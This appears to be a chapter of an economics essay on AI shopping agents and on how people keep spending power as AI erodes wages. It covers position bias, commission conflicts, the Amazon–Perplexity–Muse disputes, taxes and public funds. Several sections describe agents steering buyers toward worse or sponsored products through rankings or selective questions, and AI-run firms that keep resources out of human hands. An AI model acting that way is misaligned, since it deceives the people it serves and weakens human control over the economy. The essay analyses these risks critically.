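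### How a small bias changes a market

Suppose two washing machines are equally good and cost the same. Agents pick the first one listed 70% of the time and make 40% of all purchases, while other buyers split evenly. The first machine's share of sales is

$$0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.58$$

It gets 58% of sales and the second gets 42%, so it sells 38% more units. Here is the first machine's share under other assumptions:

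| Share of purchases that agents make | Agents pick the first 60% of the time | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51% | 52% | 54% |
| 40% | 54% | 58% | 66% |
| 80% | 58% | 66% | 82% |

The families lose nothing at first, because the two manufacturers' washing machines are equally good. But the first manufacturer orders more steel and hires more workers, or buys more robots, for a reason unrelated to what anyone wants. Human final demand, including the amount families spend on washing machines, hasn't changed. The second manufacturer can try to win back sales by making a better machine or by paying for a higher place on the page, which might be cheaper.

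A software update could also reverse the result overnight. Allouah and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row in its preview version and the top row in its official release. If all the agents in the example switched to picking the second machine 70% of the time, the first machine's share would fall from 58% to 42%, even though families' preferences hadn't changed. If families used agents with different biases, the biases would partly cancel out. If half the agents favoured one machine and half favoured the other equally strongly, sales would return to an even split.

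The example generously assumes that human buyers have no position bias. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports an experiment on choosing songs in which most AI models showed little position bias, and less than humans did. If human buyers pick the first machine 80% of the time, its share of sales would fall from 80% to 76% once agents that pick it 70% of the time make two fifths of purchases, so agents would make sales depend slightly less on page order.

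### What agents could do better

An agent can compare many more offers than a person has time for. Suppose shops sell the same washing machine at prices spread evenly between \$500 and \$700. The average lowest price among $n$ randomly chosen shops is

$$500 + \frac{200}{n+1}$$

A parent who checks three shops will pay \$550 on average. An agent that checks ten will pay about \$518, and one that checks a hundred about \$502. The agent gets most of the saving from ten offers, so it doesn't need to read a hundred results. Reading that many made some models choose worse in Microsoft's market. The agent could also watch prices for weeks and buy when they fall, as in a model by Fu and Hu that *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* (2026) cites.

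Agents can also ask questions that people wouldn't bother to ask. In Microsoft's market, most of the leading models did better for customers than a rule of buying from the cheapest business with the right menu items, because they first checked for things like live music. When Bansal and colleagues gave the agents the three best-matching businesses instead of making them search, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

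Some agents resist sales tactics rather well. A persuasive chatbot can greatly increase people's choice of sponsored books, but in the mock shop, a "Sponsored" label made agents less likely to choose a product. Low-stock labels didn't help sellers there either, though a similar sentence did attract the agents that Buecheler and colleagues tested. An agent doesn't get tired, and it can't be embarrassed into buying something because it has taken up a salesman's time. Its weaknesses may also be easier to correct than a person's, since a developer can find a bias with repeated tests and retrain the model for everyone who uses it.

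The greatest advantage might be that buyers can state detailed preferences. Shop websites let them filter by price and brand, but rarely by whether a machine will fit through a 70-centimetre hallway or be quiet enough for a neighbour who sleeps during the day. The newest models that Allouah and colleagues tested almost always followed instructions about budget, brand or colour, and telling them to put price first made them much more sensitive to price. A parent who spent five minutes describing the flat would probably get a better machine than one who typed a single sentence. If enough families did this, manufacturers would learn there is a market for narrow, quiet machines.

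Nearly half of the people surveyed after Project Deal said they would pay for such a service, but they were not typical consumers, since they worked for an AI company and had volunteered for the experiment. An agent that knew the family this well could also do them more harm than a shop assistant, because it would know that they can be persuaded to spend as much as \$750.

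## Who controls the purchasing agent

A family can't easily tell whether its agent picked a washing machine because it suits the family or because somebody paid the agent's provider. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose interests differ and whose work is hard to check.

Estate agents are a well-studied human example. Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson found in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (2008) that American estate agents left their own houses on the market about ten days longer than their clients' houses and sold them for nearly 4% more. An agent who earns 1.5% of the sale price gets only \$150 more if a client waits and sells for \$10,000 more, so she has little reason to advise waiting.

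### When an agent recommends the worse machine

Suppose two washing machines cost \$600 each, and the quiet one is worth \$50 more to the family. The provider earns $m_Q$ if its agent recommends the quiet machine and $m_L$ if it recommends the loud one. After a bad recommendation, there is a chance $q$ that the family finds out and leaves, which costs the provider its future profit from them, $R$. The loud machine pays better when

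$$m_L - m_Q > qR$$

If $R$ is \$40, the provider's choice depends on how it earns its money:

| Source of income | Earned on the quiet machine | Earned on the loud machine | Chance of losing the family that would deter the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| The family pays a subscription | \$0 | \$0 | Any |
| Both sellers pay a 3% commission | \$18 | \$18 | Any |
| The loud machine's seller pays 5%, the other 3% | \$18 | \$30 | Over 30% |
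| The loud machine's maker pays \$10 for advertising | \$0 | \$10 | Over 25% |
| The provider owns a shop that stocks only the loud machine and keeps 10% | \$0 | \$60 | None, since even certainty isn't enough |

The family's \$50 loss doesn't appear in the inequality, so it matters to the provider only if a bigger loss makes the family more likely to notice. In Project Deal, people hardly noticed when a weaker agent got them worse deals.

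A subscription still leaves some conflict, because the provider pays for the computing and can save money by ending the search early. Equal commission rates slightly favour expensive products, since 3% of a \$700 machine is \$3 more than 3% of a \$600 one. The shop owner may also behave better than in the last row. If the family's future purchases are worth \$500 to the shop, a 12% chance of losing them cancels the \$60.

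An ad-free plan helps the family that pays for it, but offering one isn't always good for everyone. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) models a monopoly platform that sets the quality, advertising and price of each plan. Advertising can give more people a useful assistant while leaving others worse off, including subscribers who see no ads. A more capable assistant also makes the advertising more valuable, because it can better identify what the user needs and match ads to it.

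A provider might not know that its agent is steering people badly. Companies usually test a new version by checking whether more users buy. *TourMart* (2026), which proposes a way to audit AI travel agents, points out that such a test counts a booking the same way whether the agent found the traveller a better hotel or one that pays a higher commission.

One possible remedy is to screen the ads. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) proposes that an ad be eligible only if its value to the advertiser, adjusted for relevance, is at least as high as the value of the answer without ads. This would keep out many irrelevant ads. But the test adds up everyone's gains, including the advertiser's, so a manufacturer that profits enough from loud machines could still pass.

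### How assistants and shops make money in 2026

OpenAI first tried to earn commissions. From September 2025, its Instant Checkout let people buy from some shops without leaving ChatGPT, and OpenAI had counted on a share of those sales, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users research products but won't buy there*. Hardly any merchants joined, and people looked up products in ChatGPT but bought them elsewhere. Walmart offered about 200,000 products through Instant Checkout, but shoppers using it were only about a third as likely to complete a purchase as those who clicked through to Walmart's own site (Albu, 2026, *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms*).

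MacRumors' *ChatGPT Revamps Shopping Features, Drops In-App Checkout* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped Instant Checkout in March 2026 to focus on helping people find products, saying the feature hadn't been flexible enough. Walmart put its own assistant, Sparky, into ChatGPT, and customers now pay through Walmart's system.

Advertising has done better. By the end of August, ads in ChatGPT were bringing in revenue at a rate of \$1 billion a year, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches \$1B* (2026), though advertising agencies had complained about poor results only days before. *More ads are coming to ChatGPT as Amazon signs new OpenAI deal* (Hale, 2026) reports that OpenAI opened these ads to Amazon's advertisers in September.

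OpenAI has also started to work for sellers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026) describes OpenAI's Business Agents, which answer questions for some American online shops. A family could therefore use one OpenAI system to question another that works for the shop, in which case OpenAI would be serving both the buyer and the seller.

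Meta launched an agent called Muse in September 2026. It has free and paid tiers, and Meta says that how people use it can influence the ads they see. Meta can therefore profit from a shopping trip even if neither the family nor the shop pays for the agent's help.

Amazon earns money from sales and from sellers who pay for prominent placement on its pages. Its advertising revenue was over \$68 billion in 2025, according to The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access* (2026). Amazon also has its own agents, including Alexa for Shopping, which started in May 2026, and Buy for Me, which orders from other brands' websites.

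Digiday's *Amazon's auction trial puts agentic advertising's trust problem in focus* notes that advertisers can see what they paid but not necessarily how Amazon set the price. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleges that Amazon secretly raised prices in its ad auctions, by up to 250% during big sales events. Amazon disputes this. A family that pays nothing would find it even harder to learn why its agent recommended a machine.

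### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity and Meta

Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose assistant can log into a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon said the assistant entered accounts covertly and created security risks. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to protect its advertising, because AI agents "don't have eyeballs", according to The Indian Express's *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*.

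A federal judge barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon in March 2026, and the Ninth Circuit appeals court overturned the ban on 4 August. Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law that applies to whoever "accesses" a computer without permission. The court held that the assistant is a tool and that the customer using it is the one who accesses Amazon. The law firm Pearl Cohen explains that the assistant runs on the customer's own device, so Perplexity doesn't communicate directly with Amazon's servers.

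The decision was narrow. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges as saying they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The judges left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

The court refused to rehear the case on 10 September, and Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies more on contract law. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that a judge dismissed part of the amended lawsuit on 1 December but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed.

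Amazon blocked Muse on 20 September. It says that Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' passwords. Meta says it can't see the passwords. Amazon also argues that a delivery app needs a restaurant's agreement before taking orders on its behalf, and that shopping agents should likewise need a store's agreement.

But Amazon's terms of service are a contract with the shopper, not Meta, as Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) points out. A family that sends Muse to Amazon may therefore be the one breaking it. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning may not protect Meta either, because Muse uses a browser on a virtual machine rather than on the customer's device, and a court might decide that Meta is accessing Amazon.

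Amazon's security concerns are reasonable, and its own Buy for Me identifies itself and lets brands opt out. But Amazon could also lose a lot of advertising revenue. If it can exclude every agent except its own, families will have to choose between an agent that can't buy from Amazon and one that Amazon owns. Shopify, which runs online checkouts for millions of merchants, has instead let Muse in.

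### "The Coasean Singularity?"

In 1937, the economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist partly because using a market is costly. A buyer has to find a seller, agree on terms and make sure the seller keeps to them. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents could greatly reduce these transaction costs.

They also expect new kinds of markets, because agents make it cheaper to find out what people want, enforce contracts and verify identities. For instance, fifty families in old buildings might each want a narrow, quiet washing machine. Today, no manufacturer would hear from all of them. Their agents could find one another, write a joint specification and ask manufacturers for bids, and the contract could hold back \$100 of each payment until the machine has proved quiet. Production would then follow human wants more precisely than it does now.

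Shahidi and colleagues also warn of congestion. Suppose each family wants one machine, and answering an enquiry costs a shop \$1. If each family asks three shops, the shops spend \$3 on answers for each machine they sell. If each family's agent asks a hundred shops, the shops spend \$100 per machine. Shops would probably start to ignore enquiries or charge for them, and a charge of even a few cents might stop most of the pointless ones.

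Shops can also make the true price hard to see, a practice called price obfuscation. A shop could list a \$600 machine at \$560 and add \$60 for delivery at checkout, so agents sorting by list price would rank it first. A good agent would check the final price, but shops would then have a reason to hide the cost elsewhere, such as in the warranty. Shahidi and colleagues conclude that only evidence can show whether the overall effect is good.

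Their hopes depend on agents that can compare many sellers and work for the buyer, but the buyer may not be able to tell whether an agent is working for them. MIT IDE's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, a summary of the paper, notes that users can't see whether an agent has a reason to promote sponsored products, and that its provider has no incentive to tell them.

### If a few providers stand in between

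Competition between assistants may not protect sellers. If each family uses only one assistant, a manufacturer must go through that assistant to reach the family, even if ten companies offer assistants. Economists call this a competitive bottleneck.

Suppose a manufacturer makes \$90 on each machine before paying the assistant. It will pay a fee of up to \$90, because otherwise it loses the sale. If half the families would find the machine some other way, the manufacturer would lose only half its sales by refusing to pay, so it won't pay more than \$45. The assistants might pass the fees on to families as free service, but manufacturers would try to recover them by raising prices, including for people who don't use an assistant.

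The fees would also affect what firms produce. A manufacturer that made a \$30 profit on each good machine couldn't pay a \$45 fee, so it would lose those sales to a rival that could.

Events in 2026 don't suggest that such a bottleneck exists yet. Merchants largely ignored OpenAI's checkout, and Walmart kept control of its customers' payments. The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026) reports that consumers mostly use agents to research products, not to buy them. By blocking Muse, Amazon limits Meta's power over shops but increases its own power over shoppers.

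The large companies are rivals that also do business with one another. According to The Decoder, Amazon invested \$15 billion in OpenAI, and Meta rents Amazon's chips to run AI. These deals make it less safe to count on competition between the companies, though they don't show that the companies will cooperate against buyers.

### Loyalty, disclosure and mistakes

The law requires fiduciaries, such as lawyers and trustees, to put their clients' interests first. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) applies this duty to AI assistants in three steps. A provider must remove a conflict of interest if it can. If it can't, it must keep the conflict from influencing the advice, and if that fails, it must stop the activity.

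For a shopping agent, the first step might mean passing every commission on to the buyer. The second might mean keeping information about payments away from the system that ranks products. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* argues that because providers train AI assistants partly on measures of how much people use them, this separation is harder for assistants than for financial advisers, whose commissions are at least distinct from their advice.

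Separation can also fail if the agent steers the buyer through its choice of questions. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, the system that makes the final recommendation receives no information about sponsorship, but it relies on the buyer's answers to the agent's questions.

Disclosure rules would miss this, since nobody paid for a place in the ranking. European consumer law requires search services to disclose paid rankings, and the FTC treats undisclosed paid endorsements as deceptive. It's less clear how these rules apply to an agent that buys without showing the family a list. *Monetizing Intelligence* cites an experiment in which disclosing an ad made people trust the AI less, which gives providers a reason to make labels easy to overlook. The experiment with the persuasive bookselling chatbot suggests that even a clear label may not help much.

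Disclosure is not enough for some products. Users can counter most sponsored recommendations by asking for a table, but *Just Ask for a Table* identifies harmful sponsored products as an exception that matters for policy.

Liability for mistakes depends partly on whose software made them. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. If the buyer's agent makes the mistake, the buyer is in a weaker position. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly all American states have adopted, software can form a binding contract even if nobody reviews the contract. The Act lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with a seller's software, but not mistakes made by their own software.

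American law limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorised credit card charges to \$50, but a purchase by an agent that a family set up would probably count as authorised, even if the agent bought the wrong product. Families in the European Union can return most goods they buy online within 14 days without giving a reason.

Providers would be more careful if a bad recommendation could lead a family to switch agents. European data protection law lets people move the data they have given one company to another. This probably covers the family's purchase history but not what the agent has inferred from it, such as how much they care about noise, so they would have to teach a new agent those preferences. Some companies may give users more choice even if the law doesn't require it. MacRumors cites a Bloomberg report from May 2026 that Apple would let iPhone users choose among outside AI services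 for some features.

### Instructions that nobody reviews

Suppose a family gives its agent twenty standing instructions, such as "keep us in coffee, up to \$15 a month". If a tenth of the instructions that still fit stop matching what the family wants each year, 59% will still fit after five years and 35% after ten. If the family reviewed nothing for five years, the agent would still be placing orders under about eight instructions the family no longer agreed with.

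People tend to leave such arrangements alone. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Liran Einav, Benjamin Klopack and Neale Mahoney studied what happens when a bank replaces a customer's payment card and the customer must enter the new number to keep a subscription. Cancellations jump at that point, which suggests that many people had been paying for subscriptions they no longer wanted enough to renew.

Hutt's definition of consumer sovereignty included the power to refrain from demanding. A shopper without an agent can refrain from buying coffee by walking past it, but a family whose agent has a standing instruction to buy it has to remember the instruction and change it. The family still directs the purchase through its earlier choice, but sellers would be responding to wants that may be years out of date.

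People bought things out of habit long before AI, and a good agent could make this less of a problem. It could notice that the coffee is piling up, or ask the buyer once a year whether each instruction still makes sense. But a provider that earns a commission on every bag has a reason to keep its agent from asking.

Requiring approval for each purchase is another safeguard, and Muse asks for it. It works only if people read what they approve. A parent who gets thirty requests a week will probably start approving them without looking, and the record will show that she chose every item. She might keep more control by approving only unusual purchases herself and letting an agent from another company check the rest.

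## How people could keep money to spend when wages fall

A purchasing agent can spend only what its family has, and most families get their money from wages. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people as a group would still have plenty of money. All income goes either to workers or to owners. If AI systems earn no wages, the income people no longer earn from work goes to the owners of firms, data centres and land, who are people. These owners can have AI systems invest it for them, so they need no special skill to keep up.

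AI systems might earn wages too, but competition would probably push these down to the cost of running the systems, because firms could quickly make more of them. A system that earns \$1 an hour and pays \$1 an hour for computing has nothing left to spend. If some systems earned more, governments could take more than half of it in tax and give that money to people.

This is the strongest reply to the fear that human spending will disappear, but it applies only to people as a group. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* itself expects extreme concentration, since few people own much capital. A laid-off baker who owns no shares would not benefit unless a government stepped in.

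### Where the money can get stuck

Shareholders can spend a firm's profit only if the firm pays it out. A shareholder can sell shares for cash, but if the buyer is another person, people as a group have no more to spend. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, consider AI systems that run companies by themselves and reinvest most of the surplus. Such companies might report little taxable profit, so governments, like shareholders, would receive little from them.

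Firms can also own one another. Suppose two firms each earn \$100 from customers. People own 10% of each firm, and the other firm owns the remaining 90%. If each firm pays out a share $p$ of everything it receives, including dividends from the other, its dividend $D$ is

$$D = p\,(100 + 0.9D)$$

and people get a tenth of that. The table compares this with firms that people own outright:

| Share of income each firm pays out | People get, per firm, if they own all of it | People get, per firm, if they own 10% |
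|---|---|---|
| 100% | \$100 | \$100 |
| 90% | \$90 | \$47 |
| 50% | \$50 | \$9 |

If two firms own part of each other and pay out everything, the money passes back and forth between them until all of it has reached people. If they keep some of it on each pass, most of it never reaches people. If they owned each other completely, no person would have a claim on either firm.

Company law makes complete cross-ownership difficult. Britain, for example, generally forbids a subsidiary from holding shares in its parent. But firms without human owners already exist. Most IKEA shops belong to a group owned by a Dutch foundation. People run the foundation and benefit from its charitable spending, but it has no shareholders to receive its earnings.

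AI systems can't legally own property today. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could get around this under American law by setting up a company, binding it to follow a program's decisions and then giving up their membership. It is unclear whether courts would accept this. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that there is no competitive reason for AI systems to own capital, because a human owner can let AI run the firm without oversight and still keep the profit.

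A commenter on the essay replied that some AI systems would earn more than they cost to run, reinvest the difference and gain a lasting lead, as successful companies do. Another pointed out that an AI system's own consumption could pass for a business expense, in which case a tax on its income would not apply to it.

Finally, a share is worth something only while a state enforces it. Kulveit and colleagues replied in the essay's comments that both property and taxes would make people depend more on the state. The essay's author asked why, since people already depend on the state completely. One answer was that people who lose their savings won't starve if they can still work, but a pensioner who loses his pension might.

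Kulveit and colleagues added that income can be collected in people's names without giving them any say over it. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the monarch's name, but the monarch no longer decides how to use it. A commenter objected that English kings didn't lose this power gradually, since Charles I was executed before they lost it.

### Wages below subsistence

People without shares would depend on whatever wages remained. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Epoch, 2025), Barnett guesses that the chance of wages falling below what a person needs to survive is about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. He adds that people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity.

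In a competitive market, workers earn what one more worker would add to output. AI that can do every job has the same effect as a huge number of new workers, who have to share the existing machines and land. Barnett uses a standard production function, and with some made-up exponents it looks like this:

$$Y = A\,L^{0.6}K^{0.3}T^{0.1}$$

Here $L$ is the number of workers, human and AI, $K$ is machines and buildings, $T$ is land and other things nobody can make more of, and $A$ is technology. The wage is $0.6\,Y/L$. If land stays fixed, wages change as follows:

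| Workers | Machines and buildings | Technology | Wage compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times as many | No change | No change | 6% |
| 1,000 times as many | 1,000 times as many | No change | 50% |
| 1,000 times as many | 1,000 times as many | Twice as good | 100% |
| 1,000,000 times as many | 1,000,000 times as many | Twice as good | 50% |

The outcome in the first row could happen if AI spreads faster than firms can build. The world's computing capacity doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge project. Barnett thinks better technology might keep wages up for many years after that, as in the third row. But technology can't improve forever. Even 1% annual growth for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about $10^{129}$, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, the fixed supply of land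 pulls wages down.

Before the Industrial Revolution, wages couldn't stay below subsistence for long, because people starved and labor became scarcer. AI systems don't need food, so the floor on wages would instead be the cost of running them. AI systems might also bid up the price of land, which would make food more expensive just as wages fell.

Some economists answer that people would always have a comparative advantage in something. Suppose an AI system can write 100 reports or give 10 haircuts in an hour, and a person can write one report or give one haircut. The AI system gives up ten reports for each haircut it gives, so it makes sense to leave haircuts to people. But a haircut is then worth only ten reports, so if a report sells for a tenth of a cent, the barber earns one cent an hour. *What will remain for people to do* lists comparative advantage among its reasons to expect that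 some paid work will survive. Some probably will, but we can't infer from this what the work will pay.

Trammell is less pessimistic about wages. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he notes that wages rise in the simplest models, because people gain from trading with machines as Italians gain from trading with the rest of the world. Much of the difference comes from land. If the table above left out land, increasing workers and machines by the same factor would leave wages unchanged, and any improvement in technology would raise them.

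### What people will pay for a person

Wages could also hold up if buyers want a human to do the work. Imas's *What will be scarce?* reports an experiment he ran with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid on art prints made by a human or by AI. The bidding rules gave people no reason to bid more or less than the print was worth to them. Separate groups saw each version, so nobody compared a human print with an AI one. Being the only copy instead of one of many raised a print's value by 44% if a human made it and by 21% if AI did.

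Imas told Patel that the number of copies made no difference to how much people valued the AI print, which doesn't quite match the 21%. On either account, people valued exclusivity more when a person had made the print. But the experiment was about art, so it doesn't show how much extra a patient would pay for a human nurse.

Other studies of creative work give mixed results. In a survey reported in *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of people said they would pay more for human-made work. Abel and Johnson tested actual behaviour in *AI Bias for Creative Writing* by giving 654 people a short story and telling them that either a person or AI had written it. People rated the "AI" story lower, but they were willing to pay and work just as much to finish it. Columbia Business School describes experiments in which people valued human art more when they saw it next to art labelled as AI-made, but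 not when nobody mentioned AI.

Besides art, Imas cites Starbucks, which tried to run its cafés with fewer people, decided this was a mistake and is now hiring more baristas. The richest fifth of American households spends 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the gap is wider for restaurants, entertainment and education. Sectors in which it matters that a person does the work, such as teaching, care and hospitality, employ nearly 50 million Americans. Imas claims only that such work will remain a substantial part of the economy, and he accepts that labour's share of income may fall.

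Trammell objects that new machine-made goods may absorb the spending. His argument starts from a case that favours workers. Let people's satisfaction from machine-made goods, $K$, and human services, $L$, be

$$u = N\left(1 - e^{-K/N}\right) + \left(1 - e^{-L}\right)$$

where $N$ is the most satisfaction that machine-made goods can ever provide. Human services can add at most 1. If the amount of human services stays fixed at 1, people divide their spending like this:

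| Machine-made goods ($K$) | Ceiling on their satisfaction ($N$) | Share of spending that goes to human services |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9% |
| 50 | 10 | 52% |
| 100 | 10 | 99% |
| 100 | 100 | 1% |

In the first three rows, machines make more and more of the same goods, until people hardly want any more of them and spend nearly all their money on one another. In the last row, inventors have found new goods that people want as much as they once wanted the old ones.

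Trammell thinks the last row is more likely in the long run, especially if AI does the inventing. He compares human services to the original Coca-Cola, whose share of American soda sales fell from over half in 1940 to under a fifth today because other companies kept inventing sodas. He also expects people's limited time to become an obstacle. If machines offer much better entertainment, people may skip a human concert even if it's free.

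In a comment on Imas's essay, he also criticises the evidence from rich households. They buy more human services than poor households do today, but their budgets show only what people buy when they get richer while the available goods stay the same. A medieval lord's spending on musicians would have been a poor guide to what an ordinary American buys now.

Even if buyers keep spending a lot on work done by people, a few famous entertainers might collect most of that money. A high labour share would then add little to what most people can spend.

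### Taxing owners

About three quarters of American federal tax revenue comes from labour, according to Korinek and Lockwood. If wages fell, the government would lose revenue just as more people needed help. Paying every American \$1,000 a month would cost about \$4.1 trillion a year, or 12% of GDP.

A negative income tax, which pays people less as they earn more, would cost less today than paying everyone the same amount. With a floor of \$12,000 and a reduction of 50 cents for each dollar earned, someone earning \$24,000 would get nothing. But if most people had no other income, the two would cost nearly the same.

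In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) recommend raising revenue mainly by taxing consumption for as long as people remain the main consumers. A tax on what owners spend doesn't penalise them for investing, while a tax on robots or computing makes firms build less. Korinek and Lockwood would tax a chatbot subscription but exempt AI that a factory uses.

A consumption tax applies to wealth only when somebody spends it. Suppose owners receive 95% of national income and consume a fifth of that, as in Imas's model. Their consumption is then 19% of national income, and a 50% tax on their purchases raises about 9.5% of national income. A 10% tax on capital income raises the same amount. If owners want wealth for its own sake, most of it might never be subject to the consumption tax.

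Korinek and Lockwood see a bigger gap later if AI systems absorb a growing share of resources for purposes that involve no human consumption. They suggest taxing the systems' capital directly, which they compare to harvesting. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax rate equals people's discount rate, which is how much less they value consumption for each year it is delayed. This rate is often put at around 4%.

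For example, suppose AI systems hold \$100 of capital that earns 10% a year. A 4% tax on that capital raises \$4 in the first year, and the capital still grows by 6%. An 8% tax raises \$8, but growth slows to 2%, so after 18 years it raises no more each year than the lower tax does. More patient people prefer the lower rate. The calculation assumes that the state can still make AI systems pay the tax.

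### A fund that owns 30% of capital

A government can also own capital itself. If a public fund owned 30% of all capital and capital earned 95% of national income, the fund would earn

$$0.30 \times 0.95 = 28.5\%$$

of national income. That's the most it could distribute, and only if firms paid out all their profits. With GDP as a rough measure of national income, it would come to about \$27,500 a year for each person in the United States today.

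The fund probably couldn't keep up these payments. If capital earns 10% a year and the total stock grows by 5%, the fund has to reinvest half its earnings to keep its 30% share of capital. That leaves 14.25% of national income to pay out, or about \$13,750 per person. If the fund paid out everything, its share would shrink to about 18% after ten years and 11% after twenty. The payout would also be halved if firms, rather than the fund, retained half their profits to pay for growth.

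Buying the stake would also be expensive. At a 10% return, 30% of all capital is worth nearly three years of national income. Korinek and Lockwood suggest that governments start early and treat such funds as insurance, since returns would be modest if AI stalled and large if it transformed the economy.

The fund would also need to own the right firms. Imas and Patel worry that it might buy Anthropic while an unknown robotics company earns most of the profits. Trammell thinks buying a bit of everything is still fairly easy because, leaving out the smallest firms, privately held companies make up well under 20% of the total value of American firms.

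Alaska and Norway both built public funds from oil money. Alaska pays nearly every resident a yearly dividend, which was \$1,000 in 2025, less than 2% of the state's average income. Norway's fund is worth around \$2 trillion and pays nothing to individuals. The government's 2026 budget proposal would take about 580 billion kroner from it, or roughly \$10,000 per resident, to pay for public services. Norwegians therefore get much more from their fund than Alaskans do, but they get it as services such as schools and hospitals, and can't choose to spend it on something else.

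A fund this large would also have great power over firms. Norway's fund is limited to 10% of the votes in any one company. A public fund that owned 30% of every firm would be the largest shareholder in most of them, so whoever appointed its managers could influence production directly, regardless of what people chose to buy.

### Who could stop the payments

| | Who decides what people get | What could stop it | How people could defend it without strikes |
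|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | The legislature | A budget vote | Votes |
| Taxes on consumption or capital | The legislature and the tax office | Lobbying, or owners who move wealth abroad | Votes, against the owners' wishes |
| Public fund | The legislature and the fund's managers | A budget vote, or a raid on the fund | Votes, and pride in a fund that belongs to everyone |
| Shares in people's own names | Firms' boards | Seizure, or people selling their shares | Courts, with rich shareholders on the same side |

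Imas worries about relying on government payments, because people who can't work would be at the mercy of whoever is in power. Owning shares would be safer, because a government that seized them would alarm other shareholders, whereas cutting a basic income might please the owners who pay for it. But shares take time to produce much income, so someone who loses a job this year would still need cash. People might also sell their shares, and children born later would need some too. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that governments give people money from taxes on AI, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns.

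Alaska's dividend shows that a popular payment can be cut even when the people who receive it can still vote and work. In 1999, about 83% of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on the state budget. But in 2016, after oil prices had fallen, the governor vetoed about half of the dividend. The state's supreme court ruled the following year that the dividend needs the legislature's approval every year, like other spending. In most years since, politicians have paid less than the formula in state law provides.

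Pensioners are a more hopeful example. They can't strike, yet governments rarely dare to cut their pensions. But pensioners have allies with economic leverage, because workers expect to retire one day and many have parents they would otherwise have to support. If nearly everyone lived on transfers, recipients would have more votes but fewer such allies.

A government that needs its people has at least one selfish reason to keep them alive, and full automation would remove it. One commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argued that even terrible governments have mostly not starved their people, because they needed them. But being needed doesn't fully protect people, since the Soviet government needed its peasants' grain and still let millions of them starve.

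*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could respond to gradual disempowerment as it happened, knowing more than they do now. Waiting is reasonable for technical details such as tax rates, but it is riskier for the payments themselves, because workers can strike for a public fund only while employers still need them.
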